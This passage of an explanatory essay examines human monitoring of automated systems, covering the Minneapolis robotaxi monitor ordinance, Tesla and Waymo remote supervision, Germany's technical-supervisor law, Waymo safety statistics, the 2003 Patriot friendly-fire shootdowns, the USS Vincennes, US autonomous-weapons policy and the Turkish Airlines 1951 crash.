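The ordinance gave the monitor an independent view, which no remote arrangement fully matches. But none of its reported terms limited how long a monitor could watch without a break or required anyone to check whether the monitor was watching. The Tempe crash happened even though the safety operator had a licence, a wage, a clear view and working controls. Robin Wonsley, the ordinance's lead author, said that the delay until October 2027 would let the council adjust the rules, so the council might have added such terms later.

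### What evidence did the authors offer?

FOX 9's *Waymo in Minneapolis* reports that supporters of requiring a human behind the wheel argued that a driverless car has nobody on board to step in during an emergency. Waymo's cars have blocked emergency responders, passed stopped school buses and driven through the middle of a police stop, according to Jalopnik's *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*.

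A monitor would help with some of these failures more than others. If a car stalls at a junction, the monitor has minutes to act and can drive it away. A stopped school bus leaves only seconds but is hard to overlook. A pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars leaves very little time, and the monitor may still be waiting to see whether the car will brake. The ordinance would therefore probably have done more to prevent blocked streets than serious injuries. None of the evidence the authors cited in the public debate measured how often a monitor catches these failures.

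Their case for protecting jobs was more developed. In *Ward 2 Updates* (2026), Wonsley said the "first and foremost" question about autonomous vehicles was what would happen to people who drive for a living. On 14 October she said that "the entire basis of this ordinance was also - how do we protect workers", according to FOX 9's *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto*.

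Wonsley cited a study by North Star Policy Action, a union-backed think tank. *Waymo, Big Tech and Democracy* (2026), Mill City Hall's notes to a local politics podcast, reports the study's estimate that Minnesota's roughly 12,000 rideshare drivers earn $209 million a year and support $561 million in economic activity. These figures describe drivers' current contribution and don't measure how many would lose work to robotaxis. The study came out on 6 October, five days after the council passed the ordinance.

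In June the council had unanimously asked city staff to research how autonomous vehicles would affect labour, public transport, infrastructure and sustainability. Elizabeth Shaffer, who voted against the ordinance, complained that its authors refused to wait for the full report. That report might not have settled whether monitors work, since the question wasn't among the topics the council listed.

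The ordinance makes sense as a jobs policy because it creates one job for every car on the road, but it would protect those jobs just as well if the monitors noticed nothing.

### The case against a person in the car

Some of the strongest opposition came from disabled passengers. Jennifer Dunnam, who leads the National Federation of the Blind of Minnesota, told the council that human rideshare drivers often refuse people with guide dogs and that automated vehicles help with this problem. Frey's veto letter also mentioned cancelled rides for wheelchair users and passengers' fear of sexual assault by drivers.

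A monitor in the car would bring back some of these problems but not necessarily all. The fear of being alone with a stranger applies to a monitor as much as to a driver. Refusals might be rarer, because a monitor employed by the company would not choose which rides to accept. Removing the driver also doesn't help every disabled passenger. Some need help getting into the car or loading a wheelchair, and a driver quoted by Jalopnik described helping elderly passengers with their groceries.

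Waymo and Frey both called the ordinance a ban in disguise. It didn't prohibit the technology, but a robotaxi that needs a paid person loses its main cost advantage over Uber. FOX 9 reports that Waymo rides already tend to cost more than comparable Uber or Lyft rides. Frey also complained that the ordinance left out practical matters such as emergency response, insurance and data reporting.

Wonsley said that if the override failed, she would propose another resolution about rideshare jobs. Neighbouring St. Paul ordered a study instead, and its council president did not rule out requiring monitors. But the state may take the decision away from both cities. According to Mill City Hall, an advisory council to the governor has recommended a state law that would allow autonomous vehicles without local regulation. Colorado already has such a law, and Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little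 control over driverless cars* reports that Denver cannot even require Waymo to share data.

In Washington, D.C., a monitoring condition meant for testing has remained in place. The city allows tests only with a safety driver behind the wheel, according to FOX 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*. Ibrahim's *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*, an opinion piece critical of the decision, reports that a bill to allow driverless service failed on a 3–3 committee vote, mainly over jobs.

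### Tesla's changing monitors

Tesla has tried several kinds of human supervision in its own robotaxi service. When the service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat. The employee could see the road and order the car to stop, but had no steering wheel or pedals, so the arrangement would not have satisfied the Minneapolis ordinance.

Tesla later moved the monitor to the driver's seat for motorway trips in Austin. In the San Francisco Bay Area, it had drivers behind the wheel from the start because California had not given it a permit to carry passengers without a driver. In January 2026, Tesla began offering some rides in Austin with no monitor in the car, while other cars in the fleet kept theirs. Videos from the first days showed other Teslas following some of the cars without monitors.

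Someone in a following car also has an independent view, but a worse one. The robotaxi blocks their view of part of the lane directly ahead of it, where a missed pedestrian would be. They can see the robotaxi swerve or stop, but may not learn what it failed to perceive until after it has acted. To intervene, they need a radio link or have to call someone who has one. A following car is therefore more useful for helping after a breakdown or crash than for preventing a collision.

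### Driving a car from somewhere else

Tesla also uses *remote driving*, in which a person at a distance steers, brakes and accelerates. The company told Senator Edward Markey, who had asked several robotaxi companies about their remote staff, that remote driving was a last resort and that remote drivers could go no faster than about 10 mph.

Even at these speeds, remote drivers have hit things. In July 2025 a Tesla in Austin stopped and could not proceed on its own. Its monitor asked for help, and a remote driver took over, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at about 8 mph. In January 2026 another remote driver took over a stopped car after its monitor asked for help, drove straight ahead and hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Tesla described both collisions in its crash reports to NHTSA but at first kept the descriptions confidential. By September 2026 the released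 data included five collisions under remote driving.

Delay is the best known of three handicaps that make remote driving harder than driving from the seat. The car has to record and compress each image and send it over a mobile network, and the driver's response has to travel back. If the whole loop takes 0.3 seconds, a car moves 1.2 metres at 9 mph, or six metres at 45 mph, before a command based on that image takes effect. Variable delay is worse than constant delay because the driver cannot learn to allow for it.

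The cameras also limit what the remote driver can see. They are fixed in place, and a flat image gives fewer clues to distance than looking directly with two eyes does. A person in the car can lean forward or turn their head to find the kerb, but a remote driver can't see anything that falls between the camera views.

The least obvious handicap of monitoring from a distance is the loss of motion cues. A driver in the car feels it accelerate, tilt and bump against a kerb, but a remote monitor may see the bump only as a small movement of the image. This could matter a good deal to someone moving the car slowly forward beside a kerb and a fence.

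In its reports, Tesla does not identify which of these handicaps caused the collisions. Delay alone seems unlikely to have caused them, since a car at 9 mph needs little more than a metre to brake and a driver who sees a barricade several metres away has time to stop. Poor judgement of the car's position is a more plausible cause.

The remote drivers were operating the cars in these collisions, so the collisions were not failures of monitoring. They show that a person can have full control and still lack the information to use it well. But in the July and January collisions, the monitor who had asked for help was still in the car and did not prevent the impact. The monitor may have expected the remote driver to stop, much as drivers in the Volvo experiment expected their car to steer.

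### What the crash counts leave out

It would be useful to know whether Tesla's monitors prevent crashes, but a count of crashes cannot answer that. The count includes only the failures that nobody caught. If monitors catch a share c of the failures that would otherwise cause a crash, then:

crashes = failures × (1 − c)

Ten crashes could mean that the cars had 20 dangerous failures and the monitors caught half of them, or that the cars had 1,000 and the monitors caught 99%. Removing the monitors would double the number of crashes in the first case and increase it a hundredfold in the second.

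One remedy is to count interventions as well, but some interventions are unnecessary. A nervous monitor may stop a car that was already about to brake. A company can estimate which interventions were needed by replaying the sensor data in a simulator to predict what the car would have done by itself. Tesla has not published such an analysis for its robotaxis.

Comparing cars with and without monitors requires mileage driven in similar conditions and enough crashes to estimate each rate. Suppose monitored cars have ten crashes in 500,000 miles and unmonitored ones have four in 100,000. The monitored cars' rate is half as high, at 20 crashes per million miles rather than 40, but the difference could easily be chance, especially with only four crashes in the unmonitored cars. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 10 to 37 crashes per million miles for monitored cars and from about 11 to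 102 for unmonitored ones.

Monitored and unmonitored cars may also drive different routes. A cautious company would remove monitors first on streets where its software works best, which would make the unmonitored cars look safer than they would be elsewhere. Assigning monitors to cars at random within the same area would avoid this problem, although a clear result could take millions of miles.

### Waymo's remote assistants

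Waymo uses *remote assistance*, in which a person at a distance advises a vehicle that continues to drive itself. In its letter to Markey of 17 February 2026, the company said that assistants do not steer, brake or accelerate. When a car cannot resolve a situation, such as an unclear road closure, it sends a request with camera images and other data. An assistant might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a route around an obstacle. The software may reject this advice.

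Delay matters much less for Waymo's remote assistants than for Tesla's remote drivers, because the car keeps driving itself while an assistant answers questions such as whether a street is closed. Waymo gave a typical delay of about 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. The longer delay would make a large difference to someone steering. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines.

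Waymo said it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If each assistant tried to watch 43 cars in turn, each car would get about 1.4 seconds of attention a minute. Some cars are parked or charging at any moment, so the ratio on the road is lower, but still far too high for continuous watching. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* that the fleet has since grown to about 4,000. With 70 assistants, that would be one for every 57 cars, though Waymo has probably hired more.

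Remote assistants respond when a car requests help, so they cannot help with a failure the car does not detect. City officials in Denver said that a Waymo treated a moved road-closure sign as the edge of the road, and that Waymo's cars had also driven into wet asphalt. Denver7 does not report whether any of the cars requested help. If the software classified the road as open, it would not have requested help, however many assistants were available.

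A remote assistant's mistake can also make a car proceed after its software has correctly stopped. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and queried a remote assistant about whether the bus had its warning signals on. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the signals were on, according to the NTSB. The assistant was viewing the scene through the car's cameras, so the error did not come from a display that left out the signals.

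The staffing ratio also depends on cars not all needing help at once. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars were designed to treat dark lights as four-way stops, but sometimes sent an assistant a request for confirmation. The company later said a surge in these requests created a backlog and contributed to congestion.

A surge of requests can quickly create a queue for remote assistants. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants can answer 140 a minute. If each of 3,000 cars requests help once an hour, the assistants receive only 50 requests a minute and are busy about a third of the time. But if 500 cars in one city request help at the same moment, the last will wait about three and a half minutes, even if no other city needs help. That is long enough to block a junction, though a stationary car is usually less dangerous than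 one that keeps driving when its perception is uncertain.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has written a version of the on-call role into law. Since July 2021, its Road Traffic Act has allowed Level 4 vehicles to operate without a driver in approved areas, provided that a "technical supervisor" is available. The supervisor must be a natural person but can work remotely.

The supervisor has four main duties:

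- to assess a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes when it cannot continue by itself, and approve it if the data show that it is safe
- to switch off the autonomous driving function as soon as the vehicle indicates that this is necessary
- to evaluate the vehicle's signals about its own condition and take any necessary safety measures
- to contact the passengers when the vehicle has put itself into a safe state

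Each duty begins with a signal or an action by the vehicle. According to the government's explanation, the law does not require continuous monitoring. The law also does not fix the number of vehicles per supervisor, so one person can be responsible for several.

The law instead requires the vehicle to be able to obey traffic rules and reach a safe state without help. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the vehicle must not carry it out. The manufacturer has to show the federal motor transport authority that the vehicle meets these requirements before it can operate. A 2022 ordinance also generally requires supervisors to have an engineering degree or a comparable technical qualification, whereas Minneapolis would have required a driving licence.

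These qualifications fit the job, since the supervisor mostly interprets data and does not have to react within a second. But they don't help with a silent failure, because the supervisor has no duty to act without a signal. Germany relies on the approval process to make such failures rare enough.

Germany has separate rules for remote driving, which took effect in December 2025 for a trial period. They treat the remote person as the vehicle's driver, so they require that person to control it directly.

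| Role | What the person can see | When they act | Can they catch a silent failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis monitor (vetoed) | The road from the driver's seat | Whenever they notice a problem | Yes, if they notice in time |
| Tesla monitor in the passenger seat | The road from the passenger seat | Whenever they notice a problem | Yes, but they can only stop the car |
| Tesla remote driver | Camera images | After a request for help | Only once they are driving |
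| Waymo remote assistant | Camera images and other vehicle data | When the car asks | Not unless the car asks for another reason |
| German technical supervisor | Data that the vehicle sends | When the vehicle gives a signal | Not unless the vehicle gives a signal |

### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Despite these gaps, Waymo's cars don't crash often, which is the best argument against requiring a monitor in every car.

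In a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven with no human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Crashes between vehicles at junctions that led to a reported injury were 96% less common than in the human benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Crashes with a suspected serious injury were 85% less common, with a much wider interval of 39% to 99% because serious crashes are rare. Kusano and colleagues all worked for Waymo, and one of them, Trent Victor, had earlier led the Volvo test-track experiment.

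The comparison depends on its benchmark, which the researchers calculated by dividing police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas by the miles those vehicles drove. They left out motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet carry the public, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drove most. They counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts as two, because the total mileage includes both vehicles' miles.

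People do not report every crash to the police, while Waymo has to report even minor ones to the federal government. The researchers therefore raised the human rate for injury crashes, using an official estimate that police records miss 32% of them. The adjustment favours Waymo if the estimate is too high, but without it the 96% reduction at junctions would still be about 94%.

Later figures also show fewer crashes. Ibrahim reports that Waymo's own analysis of 271 million driverless miles found 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. A July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile and 81% fewer injury crashes. The institute does not depend on Waymo for money, so its findings are stronger evidence than another analysis by the company would be.

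These comparisons are limited because the human benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars. A passenger in Minneapolis would be choosing between a robotaxi and a rideshare driver who is probably sober and driving a fairly new car. A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses this by comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those for recent human-driven models. Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles, but the human drivers were not all professionals.

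The evidence on winter driving is also limited, because the four cities in the peer-reviewed study get little or no snow, and Waymo was still testing in Minneapolis's winter conditions when the council voted. The studies also provide little evidence about deaths. US drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so 271 million miles of ordinary driving would involve about three, and one or two more or fewer would greatly change the comparison.

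Finally, Waymo's remote assistants were available throughout, so the studies cannot show how safe the cars would be without that support. The studies do show that a service can have a low injury rate without anyone continuously watching each car.

### Would a monitor make Waymo safer?

None of these studies compared Waymos with and without monitors, so a monitor might still prevent some of the remaining crashes. But the possible benefit is limited. By the insurance institute's figure, driverless Waymos would have 19 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. A perfect monitor could prevent at most those 19, and in practice fewer, because some happen when another driver runs into the Waymo.

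The requirement could also do harm by keeping Waymo out. If human drivers then cover the same distance, there are 81 more injury crashes. Let q be the chance that the rule keeps the service out, and c the share of remaining crashes that monitors prevent. The rule reduces the expected number of crashes only if:

(1 − q) × 19 × c > q × 81

If monitors prevent a quarter of the remaining crashes, the rule does more harm than good once the chance that it keeps Waymo out exceeds about 5.5%. If they prevent all of them, the threshold is 19%. Waymo called the ordinance a de facto ban, which suggests the chance is higher than both figures, but companies have a reason to exaggerate the effect of rules they dislike.

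This calculation assumes that Waymo would do as well in Minneapolis as elsewhere and that its rides would replace human driving mile for mile. If robotaxis mostly drew people from buses, they would add traffic, and the case for allowing them would be weaker. The calculation also leaves out jobs, which were the council's main concern.

The result applies to Waymo, but Wonsley stressed that the ordinance was not written for a specific company. A newcomer with a few thousand driverless miles has no comparable record, and its cars may have many more failures for a monitor to catch. A city could require monitors until a company has shown a low enough injury rate over enough miles in local conditions. Until then, the company would also have to report the monitors' interventions and the failures they missed, so the city could see whether the monitors were helping.

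## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

A monitor in a robotaxi can compare what the car does with the road outside, but the crew of an air defence system usually cannot make a similar comparison because its targets are too far away to see. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew.

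A Patriot battery consists of a radar, several missile launchers and a control station where the crew works at screens. The radar repeatedly measures each object's position, and the computer uses these measurements to work out the object's speed, height and direction. The computer then classifies the object and displays a symbol for it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the next step depends on the operating mode. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

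| Arrangement | If the crew does nothing | The crew's job |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | The battery holds its fire | Approve each shot |
| Automatic | The battery fires | Stop wrong shots |
| Automatic, with launchers on standby | The battery holds its fire until someone returns the launchers to ready, then fires | Keep the launchers on standby, or stop wrong shots once they are ready |

The crew can also abort an interceptor in flight.

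### The Tornado

The Tornado, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. It had just started its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when the missile hit. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry.

Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. As the Tornado descended, it met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

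The battery also checked the aircraft with *identification friend or foe* (IFF), which sends a radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The Tornado did not answer. Its IFF had probably lost power, a fault that the cockpit instruments did not necessarily show. The inquiry found no firm evidence that the IFF had answered anyone during the mission. The battery was using Mode 4, the encrypted version, and had no codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure may have disabled both modes.

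The crew therefore saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to engage it. They fired in self-defence and killed the pilot and navigator. The US investigation found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and were not negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

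It is less clear whether the crew had to approve the shot or could only stop it. In the Ministry's account, the crew decided to engage and launched the missile, which suggests that their approval was required. Hawley implies that the Army was already using automatic mode, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, called the operating protocol "largely automatic". The difference may have mattered little here, since a crew that believes the symbol is correct will allow the shot in either mode.

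### Checking a system through its own screen

The Patriot crew had a minute to act, longer than the few seconds Rafaela Vasquez had. But she had a clear view of the road, whereas the crew had only the system's report of an aircraft miles away in the dark.

The computer's criteria for a hostile missile already included the lack of an IFF reply. An operator who saw the missile symbol and then noted that the target had not replied was therefore counting the same evidence twice, though the failed IFF check may have looked like separate confirmation.

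The Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures for returning to base. Battalion headquarters had a wider picture of the airspace through its voice and data links to other units. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a crew with the wider picture would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

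The pilots also lacked information. Procedures existed for an aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the Tornado's crew could use them only if they knew about the failure. The people who wrote the return procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were. If they had, the aircraft might have flown a different route.

The Defense Science Board found the same isolation across the whole campaign. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships lacked the links to share their data or work out when they were tracking the same object. A battery could be "very much alone", and its closest contact was a sometimes weak connection to its own battalion. A US pilot also fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system.

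The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) reports that Patriot screens showed false missile tracks and displayed friendly aircraft as ballistic missiles. It quotes a reporter's account of a scare in one command post, when a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst through the door shouting "Don't shoot!" The crew that shot down the Tornado had nobody outside the system in a position to give such a warning.

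Waiting could have partly made up for the missing information. According to the inquiry, if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to engage early, which makes sense against a real anti-radiation missile because it may kill a crew that waits too long.

### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before the system fired again. They ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Ten days after the first shootdown, two Patriot missiles brought down Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 near Karbala as he flew back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk.

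The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which also labelled its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front detected the aircraft, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery itself. The reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

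In Hawley's account, by contrast, electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the command centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The director either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher would fire by itself. The interceptor used its own seeker to find the target as it got close, and with no ballistic missile there, it found White's aircraft.

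In both accounts, the centre gave the targeted battery an order before it fired. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command's summary, which says the order was "to launch status". Commanders had introduced the standby arrangement so that a person would again decide whether to fire, but the order used to convey that decision could also mean "get ready". In Hawley's account, the director gave the order without realising that it approved the shot.

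The two accounts disagree about whether the radar was tracking White's aircraft. If it was, the computer misclassified a real aircraft, but if it was not, an IFF check on the track may have been useless because no aircraft was at that position to reply. Neither account gives the result of an IFF check or the amount of time the operators had.

They also leave different impressions of who was to blame. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed there was enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this judgment hindsight bias. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted, so nobody who fired a Patriot in these two incidents faced charges, unlike Vasquez.

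### When several reports share one mistake

Central Command's account shows how agreement between batteries can mislead operators. Suppose each battery misidentifies one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile. If their errors are independent, both will misidentify the same flight only once in a million flights. But if half of one battery's errors are shared by the other, both will misidentify one flight in 2,000. Mistaken agreement would then be 500 times as common as operators would expect if they assumed the errors were independent. Shared errors could come from similar software tracking the same aircraft or from interference between radars.

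This can also happen without automation. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were approaching. He authorised his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. His observers could at least look at their target directly, but after the intercepts they probably expected to see the enemy.

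### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

Patriot's main job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board counted nine that threatened defended areas. Patriot engaged all nine, and the board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

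Suppose the software correctly identifies all nine missiles and mistakes only one sortie in 1,000 for a missile. It will then display about 41 false missiles and nine real ones, so 82% of its missile symbols will be wrong. With one mistake in 10,000 sorties, nearly a third will still be wrong. We don't know the actual error rate, but two of the 11 targets Patriot engaged were friendly aircraft.

The chance of a false alarm probably differed by type of symbol. If Iraq was unlikely to fire an anti-radiation missile, most symbols for one would be false, however well the software handled ballistic missiles. A crew that had learned this would have had good reason to spend part of its minute checking. The British inquiry found that training had covered generic threats, but had not covered threats specific to Iraq or how to identify false alarms.

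Ramos argues that autonomous weapons may work in the sky, where he thinks targets are easy to tell apart, but not in ground combat. The 2003 shootdowns count against the first part of his argument, because Patriot had to operate among thousands of friendly flights and with unreliable IFF. The Defense Science Board said that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises before the war.

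### How crews learned to trust Patriot

According to Hawley, the Army adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard had to act almost by itself, and in a nuclear attack a mistake might have seemed an acceptable risk. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, where tracks were more ambiguous. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode.

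That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each engagement and crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses, but no friendly aircraft was shot down, and the Army came out of the war with great confidence in the system. It then used less experienced crews and trained them less. Training relied heavily on what an Army board later criticised as "rote drills", which taught procedures but not how to question the computer.

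Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992, so he has some reason to present the shootdowns as predictable. But the other investigations support his main point. The British inquiry found that the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Defense Science Board said that this approach suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the conditions in Iraq.

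The Patriot crews' trust in their system resembles the radiologists' automation bias. But the crew that shot down the Tornado had much less evidence that the system was wrong, so more skepticism alone might not have saved the aircraft.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get permission, and that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so nobody knows how many the restriction would have let through. Hawley does not rule out automatic fire, because a large attack could overwhelm people who insist on controlling each shot.

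The Army later taught crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. But when Hawley wrote in 2017, training was not much longer than before, and similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

### The USS Vincennes

Teaching people to question the computer helps only if they question it when it is wrong. On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter.

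The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the airliner climbing steadily, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. The Navy's investigation concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led them to distort the information without realising it. The captain had minutes to decide and acted on their reports.

The crew made a similar mistake in identifying the airliner. The ship received the civilian code from the airliner's transponder, but an operator reported a military code, probably after picking up a signal from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had left.

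The design of the displays made these errors easier to make. The large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to compare successive altitude readings on a smaller display. Some analysts also suggest that the crew used an old track number that the system had reassigned to a different aircraft, which was descending. If so, someone may have read the data correctly but for the wrong aircraft. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) uses the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns as evidence that the way the military buys and develops software contributes to accidents.

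The difference between what a sensor measures and what someone concludes from it is important for a monitor. A radar measures an aircraft's height directly, but its computer or operator has to infer whether the aircraft is hostile. In the Tornado's case, the computer misclassified the aircraft and the Patriot crew accepted the classification. The Vincennes crew reached the wrong conclusion themselves, then reported a height that fitted it. A general instruction to trust the system less might have helped the Patriot crew, but it could have made the Vincennes crew even more willing to disregard their system's data.

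### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012. The latest version dates from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

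Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit the directive's category of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, one that can select and attack targets by itself but that a person can stop. Senior officials must generally approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts supervised systems that defend manned installations against attacks that leave very little time to respond. Patriot would probably qualify for this exemption, at least when guarding a fixed site.

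Some of the directive's other requirements do address what went wrong in 2003.

| Requirement | Problem in 2003 |
|---|---|
| Realistic testing and a low risk of unintended attacks | Very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles in airspace full of friendly aircraft |
| Training in the system's limitations | Crews had learned to trust the system and had little practice with false alarms |
| Clear information about the system's status | In Hawley's account, a director did not realise that ready launchers would fire |

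The wording of these requirements would not rule out the way the Army used Patriot, though a reviewer who took them seriously could have demanded major changes first. The requirements do not call for an independent source of information, a minimum time to decide, or evidence that operators catch a certain share of errors. A crew cut off from the wider air picture could still formally meet the requirement for human judgment.

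Hawley's experience suggests this danger is real. Patriot already had to operate under "positive human control", a term he says nobody clearly defined. Officials claimed to have met the requirement even when that meant little more than "having a warm body" at the controls. He also says that some of the same kinds of incident had occurred in tests before the war and the Army had not acted on them, so testing is not a complete answer either.

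The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) of 5 June ordered an update within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. The update had not appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian report based on the Washington Post. Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a rapid rewrite could endanger US troops and allies. In his letter, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgment.

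The Pentagon has already revised its separate guidance on choosing targets. The version it approved in April 2026 describes humans as initiating actions today but anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The change would move people from approving or starting an attack to watching for mistakes, the job Patriot crews had in automatic mode. A Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

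RTVI reports that in September 2026 US and Russian diplomats removed a requirement from draft UN rules that a person verify targets chosen by AI before an attack. Such a rule would have helped the Tornado only if the person could check the target against something other than the symbol Patriot displayed and an IFF system that was not working.

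## Airliners and the two-pilot rule

The autopilot does most of the flying on a typical airline flight, so pilots spend long periods watching a machine, much as a Patriot crew or a safety operator does. But aviation law makes them responsible for conducting the flight, which is a direct-control requirement.

In the European Union, commercial flights need two pilots if the aircraft is a jet or has more than nine passenger seats, according to *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025). Some turboprops may fly with one pilot under certain conditions. US airlines also need at least two pilots.

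Both pilots must have a licence, a medical certificate and a qualification for the type of aircraft, and European airline pilots take a proficiency check roughly every six months. The pilot flying controls the aircraft, usually by selecting a heading, altitude and speed for the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the flight path and the aircraft's systems, reads checklists aloud and talks to air traffic control. The captain is responsible for the flight regardless of who is flying or whether the autopilot is on.

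An airline crew directs the automation throughout the flight and checks it at moments set by procedure, whereas a monitor in a robotaxi may have nothing to do until the car makes a mistake. The second pilot checks the other pilot as well as the automation, and a first officer must question the captain's decisions when safety requires it.

Pilots are still prone to the vigilance decrement on long, quiet cruises. The rules also allow one pilot to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, during which only one person may be watching.

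### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots, and 120 were injured. The most detailed account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

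The first officer was flying. He was fully qualified on the 737 and had about 4,000 hours of air force experience, but he was new to airline flying, and the captain was training him. A third pilot, the safety pilot, sat behind them to point out anything they missed, so the flight had more monitoring than the law normally requires.

The 737 has two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing radio signals reflected from the ground. The left one supplied readings to the captain's display and the autothrottle, which controls engine power. During the approach, the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet. Its computer labelled this reading valid, so there was no fault warning and the autothrottle did not switch to the right altimeter.

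An autothrottle normally cuts the engines to idle just before touchdown. This one did so when four conditions held:

- the measured height was below 27 feet
- the flaps were extended far enough
- the autothrottle was controlling speed
- the aircraft was not holding a selected altitude or moving to one

The last condition was met when the crew began descending from 2,000 feet. The engines went to idle, and the word "RETARD" appeared on both pilots' displays. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, so it correctly kept following the glide path, the sloping radio beam leading to the runway. Without enough power, it could keep the aircraft on the path only by raising the nose, which slowed the aircraft further.

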